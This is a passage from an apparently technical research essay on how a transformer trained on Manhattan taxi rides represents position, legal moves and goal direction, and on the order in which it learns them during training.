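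The model's directions for different intersections overlap much more than they need to. At layer 18, 244 of the 1,600 dimensions hold 90% of the variance among these directions. The absolute cosine between two directions averages 0.073, compared with 0.020 for random directions in 1,600 dimensions. Random directions would average 0.073 in a space of only about 120 dimensions. The cosine between an intersection's direction and its closest neighbour's averages 0.668, so when the taxi is at one intersection, a reading along the neighbour's direction shows about two thirds of the signal. This leaves limited room for noise, and Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the model's failed journeys to this interference.

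Intersections whose directions are close together mostly have the same legal moves, which Beckmann and colleagues call *affordance packing*. They averaged the directions within each of the 104 legal-move sets and found that 91.4% of intersections lie closest to the average of their own set. That figure is somewhat too high, because each average includes the intersection being tested, and an intersection alone in its set is almost certain to match. A cleaner test looks at each intersection's nearest neighbour, which has exactly the same legal moves in 61.0% of cases, compared with fewer than one in ten random pairs.

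The directions reflect geography less than they reflect legal moves. When the researchers sorted the directions into 104 clusters, the clusters agreed with the legal-move sets at 0.574 and with geographical clusters at 0.192, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among intersections with the same legal moves, those close together in the city overlap a little more than those far apart (0.290 against 0.213).

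The taxi model places intersections with the same legal moves close together, which makes some confusions, such as mistaking B2 for C2, harmless for the current move. It still keeps these intersections distinct enough to tell apart almost without error. Vafa and colleagues found that trained models treat states with the same legal moves as alike, but the taxi model shows that this bias doesn't imply that the exact state is missing.

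### Does the model have a map after all?

Vafa and colleagues defined world-model recovery by which continuations a model accepts. A model has recovered Manhattan's street plan only if, after every possible partial ride, it accepts exactly the continuations that the streets allow. The large taxi model fails this test, and nothing in its activations can change that result.

Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair leading to the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test, both routes decoded to the correct intersection. The failures came from errors later, in the long continuations, rather than from placing the taxi at different intersections. The false streets in the reconstructed map are therefore poor evidence that the model represented false streets internally, though its behaviour was as unreliable as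 Vafa and colleagues reported.

The correction applies to the random-walk model. In the two models trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths, the centroids passed the 90% threshold for only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, and the street probes were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time. Some of this weakness comes from the measure, because a trained probe read position far better than centroids did in a shortest-paths model. Still, the original verdict seems much closer to the truth for these two models. Both still have a working compass, with steering errors of 25.8° and 23.2°, so a model evidently doesn't need a good map to have one.

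The evidence is uneven even for the random-walk model. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by the kind of test behind them, with successful probes near the bottom and interventions that change behaviour near the top. Interventions support the claims about position, the compass and the at-goal feature. They give some support for the street connections, from an artificial prompt, but none for the geographical coordinates, which Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the model uses. These tests also do not show that the model plans a route. The compass gives a straight-line bearing, and a taxi that followed it through whichever streets were open at each corner could reach most destinations without looking further ahead.

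## The order in the training run: legal moves and goal direction before position

Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller taxi model from scratch and repeated most of their tests at twelve checkpoints to see when these capacities form.

By step 1,500 of 300,000, the model's average activation at an intersection implied exactly the right legal moves for 86.8% of intersections, and its compass steered the taxi to within 24.6° of a chosen bearing. But position was readable at least 90% of the time at only 8.8% of intersections. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that legal moves and goal direction matured before localisation in this run. The evidence is fairly robust for goal direction but weaker for legal moves, mainly because the researchers read legal moves from averages over many visits and position from single visits.

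### The run and its twelve checkpoints

The model's 48-layer design comes from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025), which used it to test training a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues trained the model on random walks with next-token prediction alone.

Each training step used 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 tokens. The whole run covered about 19.7 billion tokens, a little over four passes through the data. By step 3,000, the model had trained on about 197 million tokens, which is 1% of the run and 4% of one pass, so it had had little chance to memorise rides. But the training rides had already covered a lot of the city by step 700, visiting each intersection roughly 9,000 times on average.

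Half of the twelve checkpoints fall within the first 5,000 steps, when most of the measures change fastest. The table shows six of the twelve. Strict decoding is the share of intersections that the researchers could read correctly on at least 90% of visits, and loose decoding lowers that threshold to 50%. The position-edit score is the share of target intersections for which the edit worked in more than half the scenes.

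| Training step | 200 | 700 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens so far | 13 million | 46 million | 98 million | 197 million | 655 million | 19.7 billion |
| Legal-move set | 2.5% | 38.6% | 86.8% | 98.0% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Compass error | 77.7° | 32.9° | 24.6° | 20.5° | 19.4° | 18.3° |
| Strict decoding | 0.4% | 3.8% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 71.1% | 99.6% |
| Loose decoding | 1.4% | 20.4% | 43.5% | 80.4% | 99.6% | 100% |
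| Position edit | 12.4% | 26.5% | 32.6% | 50.3% | 53.1% | 88.1% |

At step 200, the legal-move score was below the 9.6% baseline for guessing the most common set. A model that spread its probability evenly would give each of the eight directions 12.5%, well over the 3% threshold, so all eight would count as legal. Hardly any intersection allows all eight, so the score can stay near zero while the model is already starting to favour legal moves.

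### Dating each capacity

Here are the pairs of checkpoints between which each measure first passed 50% and 90% of its final value. For the compass, the measure is the reduction in error from 90°.

| Measure | Half of final value | 90% of final value |
|---|---|---|
| Compass | 200–700 | 700–1,500 |
| Legal-move set | 700–1,500 | 1,500–3,000 |
| Loose decoding | 1,500–3,000 | 3,000–5,000 |
| Position edit | 1,500–3,000 | 110,000–200,000 |
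| Strict decoding | 5,000–10,000 | 10,000–30,000 |

The compass and legal moves come before all three measures of position under both criteria. Counting only the legal-move score's gain over the 9.6% expected from guessing doesn't change when it meets either criterion.

The compass also comes before legal moves, but only by one checkpoint interval. The two measures have different units, so there is no obvious way to compare an error of 24.6° with getting 86.8% of the legal-move sets right. The compass test also lets the model choose only among legal moves, so a model that would otherwise have made an illegal move isn't penalised and can do well before it knows which moves are legal.

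### How much of the delay comes from strict scoring

The model appears to learn position very late under strict decoding. At step 3,000, the strict score was 21.8% and the loose score was 80.4% for the same activations.

Average accuracy can be measured without such a threshold. In the rides used to test position tracking, Beckmann and colleagues read the current intersection correctly 27% of the time at step 700, 51% at step 1,500, 71% at step 3,000 and 89% at step 10,000. By the end of training, accuracy was 100% to the nearest per cent.

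On this measure, position passes the half-way mark between steps 700 and 1,500, as legal moves do. Legal moves are ahead at both checkpoints, with 38.6% against 27% at step 700 and 86.8% against 51% at step 1,500. Linear interpolation puts the half-way mark at about step 900 for legal moves and step 1,470 for position, but these estimates are rough because the real curves may bend a lot between checkpoints. But average position accuracy passes 90% of its final value only between steps 10,000 and 30,000, thousands of steps after legal moves came near their final level.

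The legal-move score is also strict. An intersection scores zero even if seven of its eight directions are classified correctly, and partial credit would probably make the legal-move score rise earlier as well. The compass score is more lenient. It appears to be a median error, as it was for the large model, and a median can be low even if some journeys have large errors.

It is also unclear whether progress should be measured against a model's final value. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, through the training of several language models. They dated each task to the first checkpoint where its accuracy passed 80% and compared the order of the tasks between models. The rank correlations across 45 pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81, where 1 means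 the same order. When they set the threshold at a fraction of each model's best score instead, the correlations dropped substantially. They suggest this is because a weak model can reach a large fraction of its own best score without being able to do the task.

That problem is smaller in the taxi run, where the final scores for legal moves and decoding are all close to 100%. A fixed cutoff of 80% gives much the same order as before. Legal moves pass it between steps 700 and 1,500, loose decoding by step 3,000 (at 80.4%), average decoding accuracy between 3,000 and 5,000, strict decoding between 10,000 and 30,000, and the position edit between 110,000 and 200,000.

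The compass and legal moves therefore come first under each of these rules. Legal moves lead position narrowly at the half-way mark and by much more later.

### Readable before an edit reliably works

Whether strict decoding or the position edit came first depends on the criterion. The edit was first to pass half of its final value, but strict decoding passed 90% of its final value more than 80,000 steps before the edit did.

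The loose decoding measure is more comparable to the edit measure, because both require success about half the time. At step 10,000, the researchers could read 99.6% of intersections on at least half of visits, but the edit worked in more than half the scenes for only 53.1% of targets. So for most intersections, position was readable well before changing it reliably changed the next move.

It would be tempting to conclude that the model represented its position for a long time without using it. Another measurement from the same run counts against this. At each checkpoint from step 200 onwards, Beckmann and colleagues erased the encoded positions from earlier moves and checked whether they could still read the current one:

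| Training step | 700 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past positions intact | 27% | 51% | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Past positions erased | 3% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| Random dimensions erased | 27% | 47% | 64% | 86% | 99% |

As early as step 700, the model relied on its encoded past positions to work out the current one. Edits to position could not reliably steer the taxi until much later, but "readable before used" is too simple a description of this run because the model was already using position for localisation. The link between a single edited position and the next move took longer to develop.

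Some of that delay may come from the edit. It pushes the activations along an averaged direction, and the model may respond less cleanly to that push than to a position it has computed itself. The size of the edit doesn't explain the improvement after step 700, because from then on the edit stayed between 1.03 and 1.12 times the length of the residual stream it changed. At step 50 it was only 0.28 times as long, so the first scores come from weaker edits.

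The 90% date also depends on when the run stopped. The edit score was still rising over the last three checkpoints, from 77.9% to 82.6% to 88.1%. If further training had raised it to 95%, the 90% date would have moved to after step 200,000, while the half-way date would not have changed.

Early successes of the edit are harder to interpret. At step 50, when the researchers could read almost no intersections, the edit produced the expected move in 31% of scenes on average. Without an edit, the model made that move in 13.6% of scenes, so chance explains only part of the 31%. The direction for a target intersection might favour the moves that are common there without identifying the intersection. Since an average intersection has about two exits, picking at random from the target's legal moves would give the expected move about half the time. Average success was close to this at step 700 (48%)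 and step 1,500 (51%).

This makes the edit's half-way date weak evidence that exact position was guiding the taxi by then, though it doesn't prove that the early edits worked through legal moves alone. The later rise is more informative, because average success climbed well above one half, to 84% at the end, and the unedited model had stopped choosing the expected move by accident.

### Layers chosen from the finished model

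Beckmann and colleagues used the finished model to choose layer 40 for reading position, layer 33 for the position edit, layer 43 for the compass and layer 44 for legal moves. They evidently recomputed the intersection averages at each checkpoint, since they report different angles between them each time. A position code that moved to new directions would therefore not distort the results, but one that moved to a different layer could.

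This is a bigger risk for position than for legal moves. The model has to turn its knowledge of legal moves into output scores by the last layer, and layer 44 is close to the output. Position isn't tied to a particular layer in this way. In the large taxi model, position was easiest to read at layer 18, less than half as deep as in the small one.

Another layer would need an average decoding accuracy of about 87%, instead of 51%, to erase the lead of legal moves at step 1,500. It would need about 80%, instead of 27%, to match the compass at step 700, when the compass had already made 80% of its final gain. The choice of layer alone seems unlikely to explain gaps that large, but it could explain the narrow lead of legal moves at the half-way mark.

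A second way of reading position gives similar results. At layer 39, linear probes identified the current intersection with 43.6% accuracy at step 1,500 and 65.4% at step 3,000, on intersections excluded from the probes' training. This makes it less likely that position appeared late only because the nearest-centroid method reads it badly. It is little evidence about other layers, because layer 39 is next to layer 40. Repeating the decoding at all 48 layers of each early checkpoint would check them without a new training run.

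### One seed and one kind of ride

The whole order comes from a single run with seed 1234. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* how much the timing of a capability can depend on a model's initial weights. They compared ten runs at each of five sizes of language model. The step at which models became able to continue a repeated sequence varied widely between runs, and some of the smaller models never gained this ability. Larger models acquired it earlier on average.

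They also found that the order can change. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each from three bits of the input. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply when the model learned one of the outputs. Models trained with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders.

The taxi capacities are probably less interchangeable than the outputs in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment. Baherwani and colleagues designed every output to depend on the same number of input bits, so there was little reason for one to come first. Finding the rough direction of a goal is a very different task from telling thousands of intersections apart. Liu and colleagues found that the order of varied tasks stayed fairly stable even between models trained on different data. A second taxi run might well swap the order of legal moves and goal direction, or of legal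 moves and average decoding accuracy at the half-way mark. It seems much less likely to put strict decoding before goal direction.

A model trained from a different seed could also fail to learn a capacity at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that performance on some tasks splits into separate high and low groups across seeds. They also found this split with continuous measures of loss, so it isn't just a product of pass-or-fail scoring.

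The finished taxi models give some reassurance here. Teoh and colleagues had released a separately trained model of the same shape, also trained on random walks with next-token prediction:

| Finished model | Strict decoding | Position edit | Legal-move set | Compass error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with checkpoints | 99.6% | 88.1% | 98.8% | 18.3° |
| Released model | 99.7% | 88.5% | 96.9% | 17.3° |

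The best layers were also similar, with position easiest to read at layer 40 in both models. But two models can end up similar even if they learned their capacities in different orders, and Beckmann and colleagues have no checkpoint scores for the released model.

The type of ride may matter even more than the seed. The models that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths ended with a working compass but a poor position code, which is consistent with the compass coming first. But their exact legal-move scores were only 18.1% and 22.3%, probably in part because these models give legal but wasteful turns a low probability. These scores don't support the idea that an accurate legal-move set always comes next.

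### Averages against single visits

The most serious doubt is whether legal moves come first. Beckmann and colleagues read legal moves from each intersection's centroid, which averages over many visits, but scored position on one visit at a time. When they compared finished models, they used up to 100 visits for each centroid. If the fluctuations between visits are independent, averaging over 100 visits makes them ten times smaller.

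Averaging over visits before applying the 3% threshold can make a large difference to an exact-match score. Suppose that the model's average score for each of the eight directions is on the correct side of the threshold by one standard deviation, and that the scores fluctuate independently and are normally distributed. Any one direction is then on the correct side on 84% of visits, but all eight are correct together on only about 25%. After averaging over 100 visits, the margin is ten times the remaining fluctuation, so the test would almost always find the right set and the same model would score close to 100%.

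Position might benefit from averaging just as much. One could test this by computing two sets of centroids from separate rides and checking whether each intersection's centroid in the first set is closest to the same intersection's centroid in the second. Two sets are needed because a centroid is always closest to itself. At step 1,500, this test might identify far more than the 51% of intersections identified from single visits. The share could even exceed the 86.8% for legal moves, which would reverse the apparent order.

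This problem affects the compass less. Its axes come from averages, but it is scored on individual journeys in which the model has to follow the chosen bearing. The finding that the compass appears before position therefore doesn't depend on comparing an averaged score with an unaveraged one. The finding that legal moves appear before position does depend on such a comparison, so it needs a test that treats both the same way.

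Such a test would follow held-out rides at every checkpoint and score both capacities at the same moments. It would check whether the moves with more than 3% probability are exactly the legal ones, and whether the nearest centroid gives the right intersection. Vafa and colleagues' test is a looser version of the first check, since it requires only that the top predicted move be legal. All of the finished models that Teoh and colleagues tested this way scored 100%. Running the looser test on early checkpoints would give a first indication, but it is too easy to pass for the results to settle the question.

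The destination shouldn't distort the stricter version much. In the large taxi model, the compass made a move towards the goal about seven times as likely as one away from it. At an intersection with one exit each way, the move away from the goal would still have a probability of about 12.5%, well above the threshold.

At step 1,500, position readings were right at 51% of moments. A single-visit legal-move score close to 51% would therefore remove the lead over position, while a score close to 87% would confirm it. A score of 87% would also mean that the model often gets the legal moves right when its position reading is wrong. Even if it had the right moves at every moment when the reading was right, the other 36 percentage points would have to come from the 49% of moments when the reading was wrong. The model would need the right moves in at least nearly three quarters of those moments.

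## What came last: street connections and completed journeys

By step 1,500, the small taxi model got most of the legal-move sets right and had learned which direction the destination was in. But only 3.3% of the whole rides it generated stayed on real streets.

The capacities that Beckmann and colleagues call "navigation" therefore came long before navigation success. A readable record of where each street leads also came late:

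| Training step | 700 | 1,500 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next intersection (street probe) | 12.3% | 20.5% | 59.4% | 74.9% | 82.6% |
| Current intersection (same method) | 22.8% | 43.6% | 90.4% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Rides that stay on the streets | 2.9% | 3.3% | 48.5% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| Arrivals despite forced detours | 0.0% | 4.0% | 29.0% | 59.5% | 77.0% |

The rides in the third row run between intersections that are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. A ride passes if it contains no illegal move, whether or not it reaches the goal. The large taxi model made an illegal move on 8.5% of these rides and reached the goal on 81%, so roughly one ride in ten was legal but didn't reach the goal. The last row comes from the harder version of the detour test, which has a 75% chance of a forced move at each step.

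The ride tests cover only seven of the twelve checkpoints, with none between steps 1,500 and 10,000, where the share of on-street rides rose most. That share passed half of its final value in that gap and 90% by step 45,000. Detour arrivals passed half of their final value between steps 10,000 and 45,000, later than any of the position measures. They were not the only late measure by the 90% criterion, since the position edit didn't reach 90% of its final value until after step 110,000.

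### Knowing where a street leads before taking it

The street probe passed half of its final value between steps 3,000 and 5,000, and 90% between steps 30,000 and 45,000. The matching probe for the current intersection did so between steps 1,500 and 3,000, and between 5,000 and 10,000. Both probes read the same layer and face intersections that their training left out, so this is one of the fairer comparisons in the run. (Strict decoding, with its 90% threshold, passed its half-way mark later than the street probe did. Street connections therefore don't come after position on every measure.)

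Trouble reading the current intersection can't explain the whole lag. At step 10,000 the probes identified the current intersection for 90.4% of queries and the next one for 59.4%, so for at least 31% of queries they missed the next intersection despite identifying the current one.

The model may still have encoded where those streets led. The probe reads the model's state before the next move, but a model could compute where a move leads after that move appears in the sequence. The small model must have been doing something like this by step 10,000, because it already used its encoded past positions to locate the taxi, and getting from an earlier position to the current one required some information about the streets in between.

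So the ability that came late may be preparing the answer in advance, in a form that a linear probe can read. Results from Teoh and colleagues fit this idea. Their model trained to predict its own next internal state scored 94.8% on the street probe, compared with 81.9% for a model of the same shape trained only on next tokens.

### How much of the delay is compounding

If each move is legal with probability $p$, independently of the others, a ride of $L$ moves stays on the streets with probability

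$$P(\text{on-street ride}) = p^L.$$

Take $L = 60$. With $p = 0.945$, about 3% of rides stay on the streets, and with $p = 0.999$ about 94% do. These are close to the shares at step 1,500 and at the end of training. Running the formula backwards gives the legality of single moves that would produce each measured share:

| Training step | 1,500 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rides that stay on the streets (measured) | 3.3% | 48.5% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
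| Legal moves (implied) | 94.5% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Illegal moves per thousand (implied) | 55 | 12 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

The last two rows are only illustrative, since they assume independent errors and a ride length that nobody measured. The assumed length is plainly wrong at the earliest checkpoints. At step 50, 0.5% of rides stayed on the streets, which for 60 moves would imply that nearly 92% of moves were legal, and a model that had barely begun to train was surely nowhere near that. Four moves in random directions would have about the same 0.5% chance of staying on the streets, so the few rides that passed were probably very short.

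Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same formula around to ask how long a task can be before success drops below a chosen rate $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With a single-move accuracy of $p = 0.945$, a model has a 50% chance of completing a ride of about 12 moves. Raising $p$ by about five percentage points, to $0.999$, extends that length to about 690 moves, more than fifty times as long.

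Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this kind of arithmetic to challenge reports of *emergent abilities*, which small language models lack and larger ones suddenly seem to have. They scored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems in two ways. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, the ability seemed to appear abruptly in the larger models. When they counted how many corrections an answer needed, the ability improved smoothly with model size. They also created the effect on purpose in networks that compress and rebuild images. These networks got steadily better as they grew, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the score counted only images with an error below a cutoff.

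"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" states in a footnote that the independence assumption "is not true" but that the formula still roughly matches the published curves. The paper doesn't claim that every emergent ability is a mirage. It compares model sizes rather than training steps, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

One reply is that the strict score is often the one that matters. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is little help. He had also seen no substantial evidence that smooth scores on small models could predict when the strict score would rise sharply. His first point applies to taxi rides too, since a single illegal turn is enough to ruin one, but it doesn't show what changed inside the model.

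Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They tested language models at checkpoints during training and found that accuracy on two sets of exam questions stayed at chance until the training loss fell below about 2.2. The turning point remained when they scored the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

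A smoother score for the taxi run would be the number of illegal moves per thousand at each checkpoint, but Beckmann and colleagues report only whole rides there. They did count illegal moves in one experiment on the large model, and the result is evidence against a constant $p$. They kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. As the model continued the rides, it made 0.06 illegal moves per thousand when the goal was one to four moves away and 9.18 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. Long rides contain more moves, and each move is also more likely to be illegal.

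Language models show a similar pattern. Sinha and colleagues had them keep a running total and found that accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, especially when earlier answers contained mistakes. *h1* (2025) reports that better accuracy on single maths problems may not carry over to long chains of problems unless the model is trained on chains.

Compounding can therefore explain why the ride scores look so much worse than the single-move scores early on and why they later climb so steeply, but not why single moves kept getting safer. The legal-move score had levelled off by step 10,000, but the share of rides that stayed on the streets almost doubled after that. Position is the obvious candidate because strict decoding of it was still improving, though averaging the legal-move score could obscure errors on individual visits.

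### Losing the place, late and far from the goal

The best evidence about what goes wrong comes from the finished large model. At each move, Beckmann and colleagues measured how strongly the residual stream pointed along the direction for the taxi's true intersection and along the directions for other intersections. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, interference can make the signal for a wrong intersection stronger. The model often recovers with the help of its earlier positions, but if the two intersections allow different moves, the taxi may leave the streets before the model recovers.

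They sorted 1,681 illegal moves by what the activations looked like just beforehand:

| Kind of failure | Share | State just before the illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | 28.7% | An almost unrelated intersection is most active, typically with no legal moves in common |
| Fatal slip | 24.7% | A wrong intersection with an overlapping direction is most active, typically sharing a third of the legal moves |
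| Silent slip | 23.9% | The true intersection is most active, but wrong ones still promote an illegal move |
| Give-up slip | 16.2% | A signal to stop has switched on far from the goal, and the position is noisy |
| Unlucky draw | 6.0% | Illegal moves had under 0.1% probability in total, and sampling picked one anyway |
| Unclassified | 0.5% | None of the above |

The exact shares depend on the cutoffs and the order in which the rules are applied. For instance, a cosine of 0.2 between the wrong and true directions separates a fatal slip from full corruption, and the rule for give-up slips is applied before the rules for other slips. For all four main kinds, clearing the activity of wrong intersections while leaving the true one alone removed between 63% and 90% of the probability that the model gave to illegal moves.

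These failures cluster in situations that training almost never produced. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the goal make up 0.1% of moments in held-out rides of the training kind. They make up 5.4% of moments in the test rides and account for 57.4% of the illegal moves, so an illegal move is more than twenty times as likely there as elsewhere. Distance from the goal seems to matter in itself. When the researchers swapped a nearby destination for a distant one and changed nothing else, the signal for the current intersection weakened in 86.5% of cases. (The swap also makes the route so far more or less probable, so distance may not be the whole cause.)

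To test the diagnosis, they added the true intersection's direction to the residual stream after every move. The share of rides that stayed on the streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which cut failures by about two thirds. Success on the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, which cut failures by only about a quarter. The added position signal may help less with the detour rides that fail because the model stops in the wrong place. The direction for an intersection also carries its legal moves, so adding it could help even where the model had not lost its place. Still, this result and the failure categories together make a good case that the large model mostly has the map it needs but loses track of its position on it.

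Beckmann and colleagues did not repeat this analysis at the early checkpoints, where the causes may have differed. At step 1,500 about 13% of the legal-move sets were still wrong, so the small model could have made illegal turns even when it had the right intersection.

The later part of the climb looks like a gain in reliability. After training on about 4.7 billion tokens, the large model kept 91.5% of rides on the street and succeeded on 63.1% of detours. Both scores fall between the small model's scores after 2.9 billion tokens (87.0% and 59.5%) and after 19.7 billion (95.0% and 77.0%). The models differ in width and batch size, so this may be a coincidence. But the large model's position code was already about as readable as the small model's was at the end of training, and the large model's training may have ended before it could use that code as reliably on long rides.

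### Two scores that mislead

At step 200, the small model scored 0.404 on the compression test, although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on the streets. Its score fell to 0.025 at step 700 and zero at step 1,500, then rose to 0.081 at step 10,000 and 0.484 at the end. On this measure alone, the model at step 200 would look better than the one at step 45,000, which scored 0.329 and kept 87.0% of its rides on the streets.

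Beckmann and colleagues explain that a model can score well on compression by accepting the same continuations after both routes to an intersection, even if those continuations are wrong. At step 200 the model's position was readable only 3% of the time, and a model whose predictions depend little on the route will treat two routes alike wherever they lead. The distinction test of Vafa and colleagues would expose such a model, because it requires different continuations after routes to different places. A good compression score therefore means little unless the model can also navigate.

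Results on the street steering test, which relies on edited activations, got worse late in training. The correct next intersection was among the top five predictions for 59.3% of streets at step 30,000 and 32.2% at the end. Over the same period, the street probe's score rose from 72.4% to 82.6%.

Beckmann and colleagues trust the probe. They suggest that the model changed how it uses past positions, so an artificial prompt with only one earlier position worked less and less well. They haven't tested this, and preferring a score because it rises as expected is a little circular. But the model also improved at rides and detours over those steps, which would be odd if it were losing its knowledge of the streets. A low steering score is therefore poor evidence that street connections are missing. The falling score also makes the usual way of dating a capacity unreliable, because the half-of-final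 rule assumes a curve that keeps rising. Here, the rule would place street connections between steps 200 and 700, alongside the compass.

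## Why legal moves might be learned before position

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the earlier learning of legal moves to a stage in which the model groups corners by their exits. At this stage, the model represents that the taxi is at a corner with exits north and east, but not yet which of the many such corners it is.

### Groups that tighten and then loosen

Beckmann and colleagues repeated their packing measurements at all twelve checkpoints. The table shows eight of them, with the share of intersections whose direction lies closest to the average of their own legal-move set (the own-group share), the average angle between nearest neighbours, and the number of dimensions that hold 90% of the variance:

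| Training step | 50 | 200 | 700 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-group share | 32.2% | 45.4% | 62.6% | 87.1% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour angle | 4.4° | 11.9° | 21.8° | 25.1° | 29.3° | 38.6° | 45.5° | 46.4° |
| Dimensions | 1 | 5 | 34 | 76 | 115 | 167 | 194 | 204 |

When the directions for two neighbouring intersections are 11.9° apart, reading along one picks up 98% of the signal stored along the other, compared with 69% at 46.4°. The own-group share peaked at step 10,000 and then fell by nine points while neighbouring directions continued to move apart, as expected if each intersection was gaining a more distinct direction. This supports the view that grouping was a stage in building the map rather than a lasting replacement for it.

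The figures don't support two separate stages, though. Between steps 200 and 1,500, the own-group share rose from 45% to 87%, and the average accuracy of position readings rose from 3% to 51%. By the time the share peaked, position readings were already 89% accurate. The model was learning to group intersections and to tell them apart at the same time, but grouping was further ahead.

Some of the early grouping may also have little to do with legal moves. At step 50, almost a third of intersections lay closest to their own group, although the model's legal-move score was only 2.4%. On a one-way avenue running north, taxis arrive heading north and can usually continue north. A model whose activations reflected only the latest move would therefore produce similar averages for many intersections with the same exits. An untrained copy of the model would provide a baseline for this effect.

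A more direct test would be to examine the wrong position readings, which made up about half of the total at step 1,500. If the model had encoded the group but not the intersection, nearly all of them should have landed on an intersection with the same legal moves as the true one. Beckmann and colleagues made this kind of comparison only for the finished large model.

### What the training loss pays for

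Beckmann and colleagues describe the early grouping as an initial way to lower the prediction loss. A small calculation shows why it might be a good one. If loss is measured in bits, a model that gave probability $p$ to the taxi's actual move has a loss of $-\log_2 p$. Suppose two corners, P and Q, both have exits north and east, and taxis choose between the two exits at random.

A model that spreads its probability evenly over all eight directions has a loss of 3 bits at either corner. A model that encodes the group gives each exit a probability of one half and has a loss of 1 bit. Encoding whether the taxi is at P or Q doesn't reduce the loss any further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the taxi's random choice.

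The difference between P and Q starts to matter one move later. Suppose that north of P is another corner with exits north and east, while north of Q is a corner with exits south and west. After the taxi goes north, a model that can't tell P from Q has to spread its probability over all four directions:

| What the model knows at P or Q | Cost of the first move | Cost of the next move, after going north |
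|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| The legal-move set | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| The exact intersection | 1 bit | 1 bit |

This is the case in which exact position is most valuable. If the two northern corners shared one exit, the model that knew only the group would pay 1.5 bits, and if they shared both it would pay 1 bit, the same as a model with the exact position. So knowing the group saves 2 bits on every move from a two-exit corner, while knowing the intersection saves at most 1 bit here, and only on some moves. (A model would soon learn which directions are common overall and pay less than 3 bits, so the group's real advantage is smaller than 2.)

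Knowing the exact position would still reduce the model's loss, however. An ideal predictor that was unsure between P and Q could use later moves to infer where the taxi started. If the taxi went north and then south, it must have started at Q. The predictor's extra loss from this uncertainty would total at most 1 bit over the rest of the ride. A model that stored only groups would discard that information again at the next corner, so it would keep incurring extra loss, and training would keep pushing it to separate the intersections.

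A model also sees many more examples of each legal-move set than of each intersection. Manhattan has about 43 intersections for every legal-move set. By step 700, the taxi model had seen each intersection about 9,000 times and each legal-move set about 390,000 times, on average.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, show how much the number of examples per place can matter. They trained small transformers on waves whose height they had divided into $V$ separate tokens, and tested how well a linear probe could recover each token's true height. With $D$ training tokens, the error followed

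$$1 - R^2 \propto D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

so doubling the number of places required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. They also examined a much larger model that Vafa and colleagues had trained to predict planetary orbits, with 7,000 tokens for each coordinate. Its map had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. It kept the four quadrants of a circular orbit roughly apart but scrambled the positions within each one.

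### Two things the calculation leaves out

The reduction in loss alone doesn't explain when the model learned the goal compass. At a corner with one exit towards the goal and one away from it, the large taxi model favours the exit towards the goal seven to one. This lowers the loss from 1 bit to 0.54 bits, if the probabilities match the data. That 0.46-bit reduction is less than a quarter of the reduction from learning the legal-move set, yet the compass matured at least as early.

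The compass is probably easier to learn, because it needs only a rough position, which even an untrained network's activations partly encode. The same two-dimensional code also works throughout the city, so every ride helps to train it. When a capacity is learned probably depends on how hard it is to compute as well as on how much it reduces the loss.

The calculation also assumes that the model already knows which group the current corner belongs to, but doesn't explain how. The corners north of P and Q have different exits, so the group and the latest move don't determine the next group. The model must use something else, perhaps a rough position combined with the last few moves. If so, it learned to locate itself roughly before it learned legal moves, and exactly only afterwards. The data from the twelve checkpoints include no measure of rough position that could settle this.

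Trained networks often compute position in earlier layers than the predictions that depend on it. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer model on random walks through small grids. Linear probes could read a node's coordinates best from about layer 8, and nodes with the same exits clustered together in layers 11 and 12. This order across layers doesn't establish the order of learning. But if a fully trained taxi model also gets its legal moves from position, then early in training it used either a rougher version of the same method or a different method that training later replaced.

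### Broad distinctions first

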